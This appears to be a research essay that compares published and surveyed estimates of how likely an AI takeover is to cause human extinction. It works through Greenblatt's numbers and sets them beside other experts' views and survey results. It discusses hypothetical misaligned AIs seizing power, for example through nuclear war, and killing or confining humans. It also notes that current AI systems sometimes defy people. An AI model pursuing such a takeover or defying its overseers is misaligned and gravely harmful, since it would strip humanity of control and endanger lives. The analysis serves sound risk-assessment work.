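Greenblatt gives the most detailed estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He assumes that misaligned AIs have already taken over, so his figures don't depend on how likely a takeover is. He counts an outcome as extinction if the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. This includes rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI, which he counts as killing them, but not people knowingly choosing to die out.

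1. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care slightly or because someone else would pay them to.
2. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a small motive isn't enough, for example because the AIs are impatient or racing each other. People are then safe from industrial expansion in 0.85 × 0.8 = 68 per cent of cases, which he rounds to 70.
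3. There is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the motive is much larger, which would usually overcome those obstacles. This lowers the 20 per cent to about 15, so people are safe in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72 per cent of cases.
4. That leaves 28 per cent. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, so he puts the chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity at about 25 per cent. Everyone dies in 15 of those 25 percentage points.
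5. He adds a 4 per cent chance of extinction because the AIs actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to them.
6. He adds a 5 per cent chance of extinction from the takeover itself, if industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone.

The last three steps add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to "around 25%" in his summary. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, many of them in the takeover itself. The expected share killed is therefore 25 per cent plus 0.75 × 35 per cent, or about half of humanity.

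### The assumption that matters most

Greenblatt doesn't explain how he gets from 25 to 15 per cent in the fourth step. But 15 per cent is also his chance that the AIs have no motive to spare anyone, and he thinks such AIs would kill everyone if they had effectively all power. If we treat these as the same cases, and the three causes as independent, the chance of extinction is:

1 − *m* × 0.96 × 0.95

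Here *m* is the chance that the AIs have some motive to spare people. The other two numbers are the chance that hostile AIs don't cause extinction and the chance that the takeover itself doesn't. We can now change one input at a time.

| Change to Greenblatt's inputs | Chance of extinction given takeover |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Hostile motive: 8% instead of 4% | 26% |
| Extinction in the takeover: 10% instead of 5% | 27% |
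| No motive to spare people: 30% instead of 15% | 36% |
| No motive to spare people: 50% | 54% |
| No motive to spare people: 90% | 91% |

Doubling the chance that the AIs have no motive has by far the largest effect. In this simplified version, raising the chance that a small motive isn't enough from 15 to 30 per cent would raise the chance that expansion causes mass death from about 28 to 40 per cent. It wouldn't change the chance that everyone dies.

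One commenter shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but put the chance that AIs would have such a motive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The commenter allowed about 1 per cent for concern acquired in training, 1 per cent for bargains with humans in other branches of reality, and 5 to 10 per cent for deals involving aliens. With those figures, the formula gives an 86 to 91 per cent chance of extinction. Changing this one input is therefore enough to bring Greenblatt's estimate close to Yudkowsky and Soares's.

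Greenblatt's 85 per cent is too high for a strictly indifferent AI, because part of it comes from concern for people. In a later comment, he separated the two parts. He gave a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He gave a 75 per cent chance that payments from others would be enough, provided the AIs cared about such bargains and nobody offered more for some other outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84 per cent, close to his original figure. (He agreed that they are correlated.)

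Removing the concern leaves at most 75 per cent, so the chance of extinction rises to at least 32 per cent. In this model, someone who thought trades with aliens and distant agents were worthless would have to put the chance of extinction at 100 per cent.

Another participant in the discussion gave trade at most a 50 per cent chance of saving people, and went that high only because their whole way of thinking about it might be mistaken. They gave kindness at most about a 25 per cent chance. If the two are independent, these limits imply at least a 43 per cent chance that AIs in general would cause human extinction.

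### Where other estimates differ

Another commenter put numbers on the argument that people would fight back, so that a takeover would kill either few people or almost everyone. The commenter gave:

- a 29 per cent chance that everyone dies, or that AIs keep a tiny fraction of humanity in something like a zoo;
- an 8 per cent chance that a superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people;
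- a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent.

The commenter gives only one figure that is conditional on a takeover, an expected death toll of about 89 per cent. We can reproduce it by assuming that every takeover falls into the first two groups and that half of people die in the second, since (29 + 4)/37 is 89 per cent. Under those assumptions, the chance of extinction or a human zoo given a takeover is 29/37, or 78 per cent, and the peak at low death tolls consists entirely of futures in which AIs don't take over.

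| Estimate | Outcome | Chance or share given takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Everyone dies | About 25% |
| Greenblatt | Expected share killed | About 50% |
| Christiano | Most people die | About 50% |
| Two-peaked estimate | Everyone dies, or a few live in captivity | About 78% (derived) |
| Two-peaked estimate | Expected share killed | About 89% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies | Nearly certain |

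Greenblatt's estimate differs from the two-peaked one partly because of that argument about resistance. The commenter also doubted that a rogue AI would calculate as carefully as the one Greenblatt describes. Current AI systems that defy people often seem confused or openly malicious. A successor might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed itself, and then it would hardly matter how few resources it needed to keep people alive.

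Christiano's figure is his 11 per cent divided by his 22 per cent. It matches his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he gave a takeover "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of involving billions of deaths. He and Greenblatt reach similar totals for different reasons. Christiano considers war between AIs the most likely cause of humanity's death, while Greenblatt attributes more than half of the extinction risk to industrial expansion. They would therefore disagree more about a takeover by a single AI with no rival.

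People also disagree about how many would die during a takeover. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes thought that starting a nuclear war might be the fastest way for an AI to take power, if it had enough working robots to rebuild afterwards. Greenblatt guessed that even a large nuclear war would kill fewer than a quarter of people.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Greenblatt mainly about whether AIs would have any effective motive to keep people alive, but also about what counts as survival. Soares told Christiano that he was not confidently ruling out a small future for humanity on an asteroid turned into a computer, in an alien zoo or even around a star. However, he would count most routes to such a future as death, while Greenblatt defines death more narrowly. Two people could therefore predict the same events and give different chances of extinction.

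### What the surveys asked

Surveys cover many more people, but none of the large ones asks how likely extinction is given a takeover. The best known is by AI Impacts, whose researchers have run it four times, most recently in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the 2023 round, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues took part, about 15 per cent of those contacted. AI Impacts asked different groups for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with three different wordings of the cause or time limit:

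| Cause or time limit | Number who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

We can't use these answers to estimate how likely extinction is if AI takes over, because of the word "or". Suppose two researchers each put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 per cent and see no other danger. Both would answer 10 per cent, even if one is certain that a takeover would kill everyone and the other is certain that it would kill nobody.

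A February 2026 survey of 59 people who work on existential risk used a similar question about the period before 2100, and the median answer was 25 per cent. That figure does not separate extinction from permanent disempowerment. One respondent put the chance of extinction itself below 10 per cent but considered permanent disempowerment a significant possibility.

*My AI Opinions* gives a 20 per cent chance that the first AIs too powerful to stop will want to eliminate humanity. It separately gives a 30 per cent chance that, if they don't eliminate humanity, they will permanently limit what it can achieve, including by serving a regime with abhorrent values. If wanting to eliminate humanity always led to extinction, someone with these estimates would put the chance of extinction at 20 per cent but would answer 44 per cent to a question that combined the two outcomes.

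The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about extinction separately. According to Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 forecasters took part between June and October 2022: 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023) reports that the organisers defined extinction as a fall in the population to 5,000 or fewer. An AI that killed everyone except a thousand people it kept in captivity would therefore have caused extinction by this definition, but not by Greenblatt's.

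The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the answers of experts and superforecasters ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 per cent at the 95th, excluding seven people who answered zero. These figures combine the chance of a takeover with the chance that it kills everyone, so a low answer might come from someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely but would certainly kill everyone.

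The newest survey of this kind dates from May and June 2026. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of people within five years. Their median answers depended heavily on how quickly AI progresses up to 2030:

| Catastrophe happens by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
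| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Any extinction that took less than five years would count as such a catastrophe, so experts who are consistent must think it no more likely than the catastrophe. The figures are therefore a rough upper limit on the chance of fast extinction. But they also cover disasters that involve neither extinction nor an AI takeover, such as a terrorist's AI-designed plague that killed 15 per cent of people.

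MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports much higher estimates from 272 experts, who gave at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. But it defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, while the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold is about 800 million deaths.

We can't estimate the chance of extinction given an AI takeover by dividing one survey's median for extinction by another's median for takeover. Different people answered the two surveys, and the median respondents may have different beliefs. The same forecasters would have to estimate both probabilities, as Christiano did for takeover and mass death.

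### Where commentators part ways

The Forecasting Research Institute has studied why people's estimates are so far apart. For its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks examining each other's arguments. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

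The groups agreed that AI would very probably surpass humans at most economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed about how soon it would become far more capable than people in every way, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. Only some of these disagreements concern what would happen after a takeover. A sceptic could give a very low estimate of extinction risk because they expect society to respond in time, and still agree with Yudkowsky about what would happen to people if it didn't.

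In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI. They compared 7,526 pairs of conflicting conclusions about existential risk to find the premises on which the two sides disagreed. About 40 per cent of the underlying disagreements concerned what causes what, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent present facts and 11 per cent values. The shares for present facts and values were lower than the researchers would expect from how often guests raised such points.

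The split they found is mostly about whether people will be able to control advanced AI. Optimists commonly argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon, or that designed machines lack the drives that evolution gave animals. Pessimists most often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for humans. The pessimists' argument bears on extinction, but the optimists mostly denied that such an AI would exist. Greenblatt and Soares have a narrower dispute about what would happen after an AI takeover, and it is partly about a definition.

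### How much the numbers are worth

Axios notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. There are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate, and nobody could check Greenblatt's estimate of 25 per cent if AI never takes over, or if it does and everyone dies.

The people who give these numbers treat them as rough guesses. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, and wrote that he might say 33 per cent one day and 66 the next. Another researcher replied to Christiano with estimates that included a 33 per cent chance that none of the proposed categories would fit what happened.

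Greenblatt has revised his estimates considerably. In a comment on Soares's post, he first gave a 50 per cent chance that AIs kill more than 99 per cent of people after a takeover and, if they do, a two-thirds chance that they kill everyone. He later cut the first figure to about 20 per cent. After publishing his 2025 notes, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of people to about 35 per cent. Much of that increase came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

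Wording can change non-experts' answers even more. In one experiment, the public's median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 per cent with one form of the question and about one in 15 million with another that gave examples of the odds of rare events. The AI Impacts survey has a milder version of this problem. The group asked about extinction or disempowerment from loss of control over AI gave twice the median estimate of the group asked about AI advances in general, even though loss of control is only one way those advances could cause either outcome.

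An hour of persuasive argument can have a similar effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked a Harvard audience the AI Impacts question before and after the event, adding the assumption that companies develop AI largely unimpeded. Soares gave a 13-minute talk, then answered Kestin's objections and questions from the audience. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Of the 15 people who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the medians are a poor guide to public opinion.

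Greenblatt's estimate of 25 per cent could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but an estimate like this is still useful because it shows which assumptions produce the result. Here the result depends mainly on whether AIs have any reason to spare people, and that finding doesn't require precise inputs.

### Whether the answer should change what people do

Greenblatt thinks most people should make much the same decisions whether a takeover has a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of causing extinction. Humans would lose control of their future either way, and he expects that future to be much worse as a result. Christiano similarly argues that a chance of billions of deaths is unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 per cent. He also cares about humanity building a flourishing civilisation, which survival alone wouldn't secure.

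The first reason holds even for someone who cares only about people alive today. Suppose a safety measure lowers the chance of a takeover by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, the measure would save 20 million lives on average if a takeover would kill a quarter of people, 40 million if it would kill half and 72 million if it would kill 90 per cent. The measure would be very valuable in every case.

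The likelihood of extinction after a takeover matters more when a measure reduces deaths without preventing a takeover. Greenblatt mentions that such measures could save people from failed takeover attempts and from the takeover itself. They would be worth much less if the AI later killed all the survivors. The likelihood also matters to anyone deciding whether to resist an AI that is already winning, since surrender makes sense only if the AI would let people live.

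A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that if the claim of near-certain death is false, it could frighten people who care little about distant galaxies into supporting a cause for the wrong reason. The commenter compared this to climate activists claiming that missing the next emissions target would soon kill everyone. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone, but agreed that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he meant only that humans would be confined to the solar system with primitive technology.
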